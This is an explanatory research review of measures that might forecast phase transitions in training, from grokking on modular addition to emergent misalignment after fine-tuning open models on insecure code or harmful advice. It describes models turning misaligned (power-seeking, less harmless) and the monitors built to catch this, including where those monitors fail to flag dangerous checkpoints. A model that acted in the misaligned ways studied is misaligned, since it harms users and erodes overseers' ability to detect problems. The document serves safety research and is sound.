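A candidate coordinate is easier to judge when researchers already know what algorithm the network ends up learning, and grokking on modular addition is the best such case. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer computes its answers once it has generalised, then traced that computation back through training.

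### The mechanism a coordinate should track

Remainders wrap around like hours on a clock, so adding them is the same as adding angles. The network, trained with $p = 113$, uses this fact in three steps, for a handful of key frequencies $k$ with $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$:

1. It converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\cos\omega_k a$, $\sin\omega_k a$, $\cos\omega_k b$ and $\sin\omega_k b$.
2. It multiplies these to get the cosine and sine of the sum, for example $\cos\omega_k(a+b) = \cos\omega_k a\cos\omega_k b - \sin\omega_k a\sin\omega_k b$.
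3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\sum_k \cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$.

Every term in the sum equals 1 at the right answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be useful. But a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at the others, so using several frequencies separates the right answer clearly.

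Nanda and colleagues wrote the network's scores for all pairs $(a, b)$ as a sum of waves, which let them separately measure the two ways of solving the task.

- The restricted loss is the loss when only the constant term and the waves of $a+b$ at the key frequencies are kept. It falls as the network learns the rule, even while memorised answers still drown the rule out.
- The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those waves are removed and everything else is kept. It rises as the network comes to rely on the rule for examples it had memorised.

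Both measures changed gradually during the long period when the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. Test loss fell only later, when weight decay (which slightly shrinks every weight at each step) removed most of the memorised part. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far the change has gone.

The restricted loss describes progress well, but only in hindsight, because different runs settle on different key frequencies, which researchers read off the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which can be measured without knowing the key frequencies in advance. To count as a reaction coordinate, either measure would also have to predict how much longer the network will take to grok.

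A network can keep changing after it groks. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the embedding, the layer that represents the input numbers, keeps compressing for tens of thousands of steps after the network generalises. At the moment of grokking, the embedding's effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions in use, is 3 to 5 times its final value in a simple feedforward network and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer. A measure calibrated at that moment would be based on a value that is still changing. Generalisation may not last either. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a transformer trained on modular addition for far longer than usual fell back to chance on unseen examples while its training accuracy stayed perfect.

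### One direction with most of the movement

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, looked for a coordinate without using the known mechanism. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 parameters on half the table for each of six operations modulo 97, with three seeds per operation. The networks generalised on four operations ($a+b$, $a-b$, $ab$ and $a^2+b^2$) after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average, but never on the other two ($a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$). Xu also trained every combination of operation and seed without weight decay.

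Chance had little influence on whether these networks generalised. When Xu varied the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.01, the same four operations generalised at every rate and the other two never did. The committor is therefore 1 for those four operations and 0 for the other two from the first step, so only the timing is left to predict. The runs without weight decay may be more interesting, since one of the 12 on the four learnable operations unexpectedly generalised at step 41,700.

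Xu saved the attention weights every 100 steps and applied PCA to each matrix's displacement from its starting point. In the runs that grokked, the first component explained 68–83% of the variance, which was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the share for random walks with steps of the same length.

This rules out a pure random walk, but not a random walk with steady drift. Over 30 checkpoints, a steady drift of only 0.12 to 0.29 times the random movement per checkpoint would raise a random walk's share from about 61% to 68–83%. Weight decay is an obvious source of drift. At Xu's settings, it alone would shrink the contribution of the starting weights to about 5% of its original size by step 2,900, which pulls each matrix along a fixed line towards zero whatever the network is learning.

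*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026), a later paper, supports the suspicion that the leading direction mixes different processes. On two other tasks, the gradient drives the leading direction of the weight updates before grokking. At grokking, weight decay aligns with this direction, which becomes an axis of compression. Small movements along it then make little difference to the network, but removing it does over 4,000 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The direction apparently doesn't keep the same meaning throughout the transition, as a coordinate should.

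### The commutator defect

Xu's second measure asks whether the order of two training steps matters. Take two random batches, $A$ and $B$, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$. Starting from the same weights $\theta$, take a step on $A$ and then one on $B$:

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta - \eta g_A(\theta) - \eta g_B(\theta - \eta g_A(\theta)).$$

Define $\theta_{BA}$ in the same way with the order reversed. The commutator defect is

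$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B \rVert}.$$

For small steps, $\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$, where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the matrices of second derivatives of the loss on each batch. The defect is zero if the gradients don't change with the parameters, and Xu uses it to measure curvature.

But the numerator contains one gradient per term and the denominator contains two. If the curvature stayed the same while the gradients shrank tenfold, $\mathcal{D}$ would grow tenfold. Gradients shrink as a network memorises its training data, so some of the rise in $\mathcal{D}$ may only show that the network has nearly fitted that data, although curvature often shrinks as well.

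Xu dates the onset of the rise to the first step at which the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs at the standard learning rate, the onset came before test accuracy reached 90%, by 600 to 1,600 steps and by 1,117 on average. If onset and generalisation were equally likely to come first, this would happen by chance once in 4,096 tries, but that comparison does not test whether the onset can forecast when generalisation will happen. Training accuracy also reaches 100% before test accuracy rises in every run, by the definition of grokking, and it does not indicate when generalisation will follow.

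The defect doesn't identify which runs will generalise either. It grew at least 513-fold in runs that grokked and at most 47-fold in runs on the two operations that never did, but the curves overlap early on, so the gap is clear only in retrospect. On operations that grok, removing weight decay left the defect accelerating about as much, but those runs usually didn't generalise. Xu combined the defect with the other geometric signals and concluded that even together they don't predict generalisation in advance.

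Xu describes the rise as necessary for grokking, which also seems too strong. Of the 72 runs on operations that grok (four operations, six learning rates and three seeds), only 43 had a detectable onset. At the highest learning rates, the defect stayed small and the networks still generalised.

### What the interventions show

To find out whether the dominant directions matter causally, Xu took 16 of them from a completed run and retrained the network, changing the gradient from step 500 onward:

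$$g \;\to\; g_{\parallel} + (1-s)\,g_{\perp}.$$

Here $g_{\parallel}$ is the part of the gradient within the 16 directions, $g_{\perp}$ is the rest, and $s$ is the suppression strength. At $s = 1$, none of the 12 runs generalised. Runs confined to 16 random directions also failed to generalise, so this result mainly shows that 16 directions are too few.

At $s = 0.75$, suppressing movement outside the dominant directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while the same treatment with random directions shifted it by less than 50 steps. Xu takes the difference as evidence that the dominant directions are special. However, 16 random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so the random version multiplies nearly the whole gradient by 0.25. The Adam optimiser largely cancels such rescaling, so this control would have had little effect whichever directions mattered.

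The delay still implies that some of the movement grokking requires lies outside the dominant directions. At $s = 0.75$, those directions get four times their usual weight relative to everything else, and the network generalises later.

Xu also pushed the weights along the commutator direction every 50 steps, with each push 50 to 500 times as large as a normal gradient step. All 27 runs generalised at about the usual time, around step 3,200, with no detectable difference between these pushes and random ones. A rising defect therefore accompanies grokking on this task but does not cause it.

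The dominant direction could still be a predictor. A molecule may also fail to react if a chemist freezes every atom outside the reaction coordinate, because the other atoms have to make room. To be a reaction coordinate, the position along the direction would have to separate networks that are about to generalise from networks at the same step that will take much longer. Xu did not test this. Xu also did not compare the direction with the restricted loss, which would have shown whether it follows the Fourier mechanism or just the weight decay.

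### Brackets and commands

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) repeated the measurements on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings of brackets predicts how deeply nested each position in a string is.

The defect rose before generalisation in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of 12 on SCAN. The twelfth generalised without a detectable onset. The timing of the onset was a poor guide to the timing of grokking, as runs that differ only in their seed show:

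| Task and learning rate | Onset of the defect (step) | Generalisation (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200, 200, 200 | 2,900, 4,400, 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000, 9,000, 13,500 | 44,000, 32,000, 29,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000, 1,500, 1,500 | 1,800, 4,000, 16,000 |

In the second row, the run with the earliest warning was the last to generalise.

Xu emphasises that the warning's lead time grows as training slows, following a power law. On SCAN, the fitted lead time is $0.149\,t^{1.18}$, where $t$ is the step at which the network generalises. Because the exponent is above 1, the fitted lead time exceeds $t$ itself once $t$ passes about 39,000 steps. Xu's slowest SCAN run took 115,000 steps, so the formula puts its onset before training began. In the data, the onset at low learning rates comes within the first few percent of training, which leaves nearly the whole run in which grokking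 might happen.

The other findings partly replicated. On Dyck, the first component's share of the variance peaked at step 600 in a run that generalised at step 2,900. On SCAN, the share was still rising when the network generalised, so a fall in this share does not always precede generalisation.

Increasing the defect sped up grokking on Dyck, from about 2,900 steps to 1,500 with a single large kick. On SCAN, a similar kick prevented generalisation within the training budget. Milder noise led to generalisation at about 8,500 steps, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for the unmodified runs. Xu reports this as 32% faster than the fastest unmodified run, but the difference is about 11%, which could easily be chance. Suppressing movement outside the main directions delayed or prevented generalisation on both tasks.

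### Oscillations in the early loss

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made an earlier attempt to forecast grokking from the training loss alone. They noticed that the loss oscillates early in runs that later generalise. They filtered out its slow trend over the first 400 steps and measured the variance of what remained, called the spectral energy. Across a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths for modular addition, a map of this energy resembled a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps.

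Notsawo and colleagues forecast grokking after 4% of the run, but their evidence is a visual resemblance between two maps. The forecast is also about which settings lead to grokking, as a chemist might predict from the temperature whether a reaction will happen. They used all the training data in every step, so data order played no part, and their result doesn't show that oscillations could distinguish two runs with identical settings. Higher learning rates also increase the oscillations without necessarily leading to generalisation.

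### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much room there is around a solution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the allowed range is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, $\lambda = 1/4$. A lower coefficient means that more settings of the weights do the job almost equally well. For a network, researchers estimate it by sampling weights near $w^*$ with noisy gradient descent and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

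$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\,\big(\langle L(w) \rangle - L(w^*)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples.

The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, will prefer roughly the solution that minimises $nL + \lambda \ln n$. If a memorising network and a generalising one fit the training data equally well, the learner will prefer the one with the lower coefficient $\lambda$. This prediction applies to a learner in equilibrium and doesn't tell us when a training run will reach that solution.

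There is little evidence that the coefficient gives advance warning. On modular addition, rough estimates of it change at about the time the test loss starts to fall, so there it detects the transition rather than predicting it. In toy models that pack several features into a few dimensions, it has changed before the loss did, though it's unclear whether the lead is long enough to be useful.

### Critical slowing down

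Ecologists and climate scientists look for tipping points by watching how a system recovers from small disturbances. Near a stable state where the curvature is $\kappa$ and the temperature $T$, a disturbance $x$ follows

$$dx = -\kappa x\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW.$$

In a valley with curvature $\kappa$ and noise of strength $T$, a small displacement from the bottom dies away over a time $1/\kappa$, and the variance of the fluctuations is $T/\kappa$. If the valley flattens before a transition and $\kappa$ falls to a quarter of its value, recovery takes four times as long and, with $T$ fixed, the variance is four times as large. This is called critical slowing down. $T$ also changes during training, so a change in the variance may reflect the learning rate or how well the network fits its data instead of the shape of the valley.

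Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, built a warning signal for training on this idea. They choose a set of probe examples, record the loss on each one over a sliding window of training steps, and compute the covariance matrix of these losses. If its eigenvalues are $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$ with mean $\bar\mu$, the two signals are

$$\text{SHC} = \frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \mu_i)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2}.$$

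The spectral heat capacity rises when many losses start to fluctuate together. The participation ratio is roughly the number of independent patterns of fluctuation. If the losses on 100 examples fluctuate independently, each with variance 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 100. If one shared pattern accounts for half the total variance and the rest is spread evenly, the heat capacity rises to about 24 and the participation ratio falls to about 4.

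Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions, in which the valley flattens continuously. According to *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, an explainer by one of the two, a first-order jump between separate valleys gives no warning through slowing down, because neither valley has to flatten first. Bi and colleagues could not determine the order of the grokking transition, so it's uncertain whether the theorem covers grokking.

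The rule has an exception when the old valley disappears. In the double well with a steady pull $F$, the curvature of the left valley falls from $8h$ at $F = 0$ to about $4.4h$ at $F = h$ and about $1.1h$ at $F = 1.5h$, just before the valley vanishes. If the pull increased slowly, the falling curvature would therefore give plenty of warning. But fine-tuning on harmful data applies the new pull all at once, so the valley may be gone before anyone can measure its curvature.

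Hennick and Corlouer tested their signals on deep linear networks, grokking, emergent misalignment and the formation of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns in text). According to *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, the heat capacity worked as an early signal in essentially all of these settings without tuning. The range of settings is encouraging, but they already knew when each transition happened and checked when the signal spiked relative to it. A forecaster would also need to know how often the signal spikes when no transition follows.

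The heat capacity seems likely to give false alarms. If the losses on all the probe examples fall steadily during a window, a single pattern explains nearly all their variance and the heat capacity rises, even though the network is just learning gradually. A reader of the explainer raised a similar objection. The heat capacity is also sensitive to the overall amount of noise. Doubling the size of every fluctuation multiplies it by 16 and leaves the participation ratio unchanged.

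The choice of probe examples also limits the method, as the explainer acknowledges. For modular addition, a small random sample of the table is enough because every entry depends on the same rule. But a language model's losses on ordinary text might hardly change while it learns to deceive, so researchers would have to guess in advance which examples would reveal the deception.

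## Does fine-tuning into misalignment move a model along one direction?

In grokking, the direction in which the weights moved most reflected both learning and weight decay. With language models, researchers can instead choose directions for their meaning and fix them before training starts. Nghiem and colleagues tracked drift along seven such directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

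### One axis explains most of the drift

They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Each run used LoRA of rank 16 and went through 1,000 examples twice. Let $d_t$ be the direction for trait $t$, and let $\bar h^{(k)}$ be the average activation over the 115 neutral prompts at checkpoint $k$. The drift along trait $t$ is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \frac{(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)})\cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)} \rVert}.$$

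The division makes the models comparable, because the typical length of their activations differs about 80-fold.

The calibration used four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture that includes some harmful requests with compliant answers. Three seeds for each model and dataset gave 48 runs. The drift at the end of each run is a set of seven numbers. In a PCA of these 48 drifts, one axis explains 78.6% of the variance. Fine-tuning moves models along this axis toward less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking.

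The 48 drifts are the endpoints of separate runs, so the cosine curves of a random walk can't be responsible. Correlated traits could be. The directions for desirable traits point partly away from those for undesirable ones, so a single movement registers on several traits at once. Nghiem and colleagues ran three controls:

- They replaced each drift with a random one of the same length and measured it along the same seven traits. In 95% of 1,000 repetitions, the first component explained less than 54.5% of the variance. Chance and correlated traits can therefore produce more than half of the variance on one axis, and the real figure is 24 points higher.
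- They removed the correlations between the traits by replacing each drift $\Delta$ with $G^{-1/2}\Delta$, where $G$ contains the inner products of the trait directions. The first component then explained 67–98% within each model, but only 56.9% across all four.
- They applied PCA to the full activations, without any traits. The first component explained 37–78%, compared with at most 13–24% in 95% of random repetitions.

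The random controls are a weaker test than they appear because they assume every run is independent, while three seeds trained on the same data probably end up close together. If each of the four datasets pushed a model in its own unrelated direction, the same for all three seeds, and one pushed it twice as far as the others, the first component of the full activations would still explain about 60% of the variance. Only Gemma's 78% is clearly above that.

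Leaving out data is a better check of the trait axis's stability. When Nghiem and colleagues dropped any one of the four datasets and recomputed the axis, its cosine with the original was at least 0.989. When they added three new datasets, the cosine was 0.992. The axis is therefore stable, but this doesn't show that it measures misalignment.

### Harmless training can move a model the same way

In Llama and Gemma, almost every dataset, including the maths problems, moved the model in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.98 to the main axis. Bad medical advice moved these two models further in that direction than maths did. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmless datasets also moved the model less far, and their direction matched the axis less closely.

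The cleanest comparison used a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt, then trained each model on either the reckless or the safe answers.

| Model | Drift from safe answers, as a share of drift from reckless ones | Misaligned after reckless answers | Misaligned after safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 72% | 22.2% | 0% |
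| Qwen | 65% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Mistral | about 36% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Gemma | about 31% | 21.7% | 0% |

Llama can evidently move most of the distance along the main axis without becoming misaligned. Two other Llama runs ended at the same point on that axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. Position can also mislead during long training. An alarm based only on position along the axis went off at about 69% of checkpoints during 626 steps of training on Alpaca, a harmless dataset.

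### The monitor keeps pace with behavior

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that estimates the current misalignment rate from the drift. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The measured rate was above the 6% threshold in 217 of these checkpoints.

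| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance moved in activation space | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The meaning of the directions matters, since seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humor and formality missed 36.9%. But seven traits are not really necessary. Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, using only the calibration data to decide which to drop. The last one left was honesty, which missed only 2.8% by itself.

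Honesty has a fairly small weight on the main axis. Harmlessness and helpfulness have the two largest, yet a monitor that used those two and power-seeking missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. A single direction can therefore be enough to detect misalignment in these runs, but it isn't the direction along which the models move most. In the earlier example, PCA similarly picked the fast variable over the slow one.

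The lead times don't support the idea that the monitor predicts misalignment, even though all five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the 6% line. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured crossing four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and after it four times. The median lead was zero steps and the mean was 0.4, with a range from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. A monitor that tracked current behavior with small errors in both directions would give this pattern.

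The best case was Llama on risky financial advice, with an average lead of 10 steps, or one checkpoint. Even that lead is hard to interpret because the crossing is uncertain. The models answered 72 questions once each at every checkpoint, so a run usually crossed the threshold when five answers counted as misaligned. With 72 answers, an estimate of a true 6% rate has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

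### New models and misaligned starting points

The monitor can fail badly outside the conditions in which Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it. They applied monitors fitted to the four smaller models to two models with 14 billion parameters. On Phi-4, the random forest missed no dangerous checkpoints. On the larger Qwen 2.5, it missed all 55, while a simpler linear monitor missed 34.5%. Refitting the random forest on Qwen's runs reduced its misses to 16.4%.

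The calibration data must also contain enough misaligned checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld all the advice datasets from calibration but kept extreme sports, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they withheld extreme sports too, it missed 68%. That left only three dangerous checkpoints in the calibration data for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma.

The monitor failed more fundamentally when the starting model was already misaligned. The original version never raised an alarm, and a recalibrated one flagged every checkpoint, safe or not, at any threshold up to 15%. One likely reason is that drift measures distance from the starting point, so a misaligned starting model has a drift of zero. A given shape of alanine dipeptide has the same φ and ψ values wherever the simulation started. A coordinate for training should likewise depend on the model's current state.

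### Different data, different misalignment directions

Researchers can also define a direction from the misaligned model itself, as a difference between average activations. Soligo and colleagues found that such directions were similar across datasets, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and argued that different kinds of harmful training converge on one representation of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a wider range of data.

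| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The last row is the most informative because both datasets have the same content. Format alone changed the direction considerably. Across the datasets that Li and colleagues converted, the code version also produced about half as much misalignment as the advice version.

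They then removed a chosen direction from the activations of the Olmo model trained on medical advice as it answered. Without this ablation, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues did not report the effect of removing a random direction, so the rise might not be specific to the insecure-code direction. The rise also doesn't occur in every experiment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-32B, and removing the insecure-code direction did not eliminate the misalignment that came from medical advice.

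Drake and Eberstadt also found that raw cosines can exaggerate agreement. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two directions may look similar just because both contain much of this common variation. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, reduced the cosine between the directions for financial advice and extreme sports from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest whitened cosine among their four datasets was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. For comparison, training on the same insecure code with different seeds gave 0.75 to 0.84. Li and colleagues' 0.77 for medical and financial advice is a raw cosine, so common variation may account for some of it too.

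These results are compatible with Nghiem and colleagues' single axis. Their axis describes how a model's average response to neutral prompts changes, so it includes the general effects of fine-tuning. The misalignment directions leave out some of those effects. Models can therefore shift along the same axis even if their bad answers depend on different directions.

### Distance from the training data

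Li and colleagues propose a different predictor, which they can compute before any harmful training. They run the original model on the training prompts and average its activations to get a center $\mu$. For a new prompt $x$ with activation $h(x)$, the distance is

$$D(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

They computed this for 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' questions. GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil). Prompts closer to the training data got worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern comes from the fine-tuning.

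However, Li and colleagues calculated the −0.73 correlation after sorting the prompts by distance and averaging the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of −0.73 across groups of 20 corresponds to about −0.23 across single prompts, which would explain around 5% of the variance. The −0.73 also comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

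Distance predicts harm poorly when a prompt changes but its meaning stays the same. Li and colleagues paraphrased the eight standard questions and also added random tokens to the end, which changed the answers a lot. Distance then correlated with harm at between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction they fitted directly to the harm scores had correlations from 0.33 to 0.75.

The predictor predicts which questions a model will answer badly after harmful training, but not whether or when a run will become misaligned. $D(x)$ depends only on the original model and the data, so it stays the same throughout training. The predictor still matters for the evaluation because a score that defines "misaligned" will depend on how close its questions are to the training data.

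### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with rank-32 LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. Over four seeds, 3.41% of the chat version's answers were misaligned after LoRA, but only 0.34% were after full fine-tuning. A control run that used the same training software and learning rate for both methods showed a similar difference, 3.50% against 0.12%.

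The misalignment axis $\hat P$ is the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In the chat model, the drift from LoRA had a cosine of +0.11 with $\hat P$ and the drift from full fine-tuning had a cosine of −0.10, so the two methods seem to move the model in opposite directions along this axis.

Nghiem and colleagues found almost the reverse when they repeated their held-out runs with full fine-tuning and compared the seven-trait drifts with those from LoRA. In the 24 dangerous runs, the cosine between the two methods' drifts was at least 0.91, with a median of 0.98.

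The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose two drifts are identical except along $\hat P$, where one has a cosine of +0.11 and the other −0.10. The cosine between the drifts is then

$$\sqrt{1-0.11^2}\,\sqrt{1-0.10^2} - 0.11\times 0.10 \approx 0.98,$$

which happens to equal Nghiem and colleagues' median. Movement along $\hat P$ makes up only about 1% of the squared length of either drift, so the methods can disagree about it and still agree about nearly everything else.

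Most of the movement in Drake and Eberstadt's runs had little to do with harm. They drew a second axis from the original base model to the chat model, which captures everything that changed between the two. All their chat-model runs moved back along this axis toward the base model, whether the code was secure or insecure and whichever method they used. The cosines were between −0.75 and −0.80, so this axis accounts for more than half of the squared movement.

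The evidence for a reversal along $\hat P$ is also weaker than it first appeared, because Drake and Eberstadt initially measured drift on the same answers they used to define the axis. On an independent set of answers, both methods moved the chat model backward, with cosines of −0.04 for LoRA and −0.21 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's cosine was still the higher of the two, but the signs remained opposite only in the base model. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the chat model backward about as much as full fine-tuning on insecure code did, so this movement isn't a response to harmful data.

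The difference in behavior remains, and the training data probably explain most of it. Nghiem and colleagues compared the two methods on risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, but did not try full fine-tuning on insecure code. When Drake and Eberstadt switched to bad medical advice, both methods caused misalignment in the chat model (25.1% with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning). So both studies find that training on harmful advice causes misalignment with either method. Model size may matter too, since LoRA on insecure code made at most about 2% of answers misaligned in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

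Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small LoRA update cannot easily build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses a general tendency toward misalignment the model already has. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow task directly. Their runs with different ranks and learning rates fit this account fairly well. The table orders these runs by training loss and counts only coherent answers in prose, because many of the models answered in code.

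| LoRA rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 1.7% |

Misalignment rises and then falls as the model fits the code better. Each row is one run with one seed, so this doesn't prove that a single run would become misaligned and then recover. If runs do behave this way, misalignment is an intermediate stage, and a coordinate that only measures training progress would give the wrong forecast. Full fine-tuning doesn't follow the same curve. One such run ended with a loss of 0.178, almost the same as in the third row, but only 1.6% of its coherent prose was misaligned.

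### Order parameters and forecasts

Nearly everything these studies measured is an order parameter or a candidate for one. Drake and Eberstadt built their axis from the contrast between good and bad answers, so it separates the two kinds of behavior by construction. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor estimates only current misalignment.

We can't tell from the two Llama runs that ended at the same point on the main axis whether drift could also forecast the outcome. A committor is defined for one training process, and these runs used different data, so the same position could correspond to a different chance of misalignment in each. A fair test needs runs on the same data with different outcomes, and Nghiem and colleagues' held-out LoRA runs include no such cases. All 24 runs on financial advice and misinformation crossed the 6% line and all 12 on number sequences stayed below it, so the outcome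 depended only on the dataset, and drift could help predict only the timing.

Drake and Eberstadt report one such case. With LoRA on insecure code, four of their five seeds gave between 2.9% and 5.5% misaligned answers in the chat model. The fifth gave 0.12%, or one answer in 800, the same as its secure-code control. Yet it had moved 6.6 units along $\hat P$, close to the five-seed average of 7.9 (standard deviation 1.2), so one would have expected it to be misaligned. This is a single run measured at its end, but it suggests that $\hat P$ leaves out something that matters, as φ and ψ left out θ.

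Another of their measurements could in principle be used to predict misalignment. Before training, they shifted the chat model's activations along $\hat P$ and recorded how the training loss changed. A negative slope means that moving toward misalignment would help the model fit the data. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code at 32 billion parameters and about +0.02 at 7 billion, where LoRA caused little misalignment. But it was also −0.37 for secure code, which left the model aligned. The slope may help compare models or datasets, but it couldn't have singled out the fifth seed, because every seed starts from the same model and so has the same slope.

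Timing could first be tested on Nghiem and colleagues' existing runs, without new training. Someone could refit the monitor to predict the misalignment rate 20 steps later, using only checkpoints that are still below the line. The test would be whether drift improves on a forecast from the current rate and the step number.

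## How suddenly does misalignment appear during fine-tuning?

Forecasting the onset of misalignment, or finding a reaction coordinate for it, assumes that misalignment begins at an identifiable point in training. If a model behaves well for most of a run and then changes within a few steps, two runs could have the same alignment score before the change but behave differently later, and a reaction coordinate could distinguish them. If alignment instead gets a little worse at every step, the onset depends on the threshold someone chooses, and the current score already measures progress toward misalignment fairly well.

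### The last safe step

Schreiber and Goldstein tried to find when misalignment began in 12 open models trained on insecure code. They had checkpoints of each model complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. For comparison, they also trained the same models on secure code. The last safe step is the latest checkpoint at which the scores of the two versions do not differ significantly (p ≥ 0.05).

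Seven runs ended up misaligned by this test. The table also shows how much of the coding task each model had learned by its last safe step. The final column gives the last safe step on a second test, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular but false answers.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step, alignment | Task learned by then | Last safe step, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% | 12 |
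| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% | No significant drop |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% | No significant drop |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned on both seeds. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned the task. The sequence resembles grokking, but misalignment appears late only relative to task learning, not to the full training run. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned nearly all of the task in eight steps, so its last safe step came a fifth of the way through a run of about 40 steps. In its first run, the difference from the secure version stayed near zero until step 8 and then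 grew sharply, which is the study's clearest sign of an abrupt onset.

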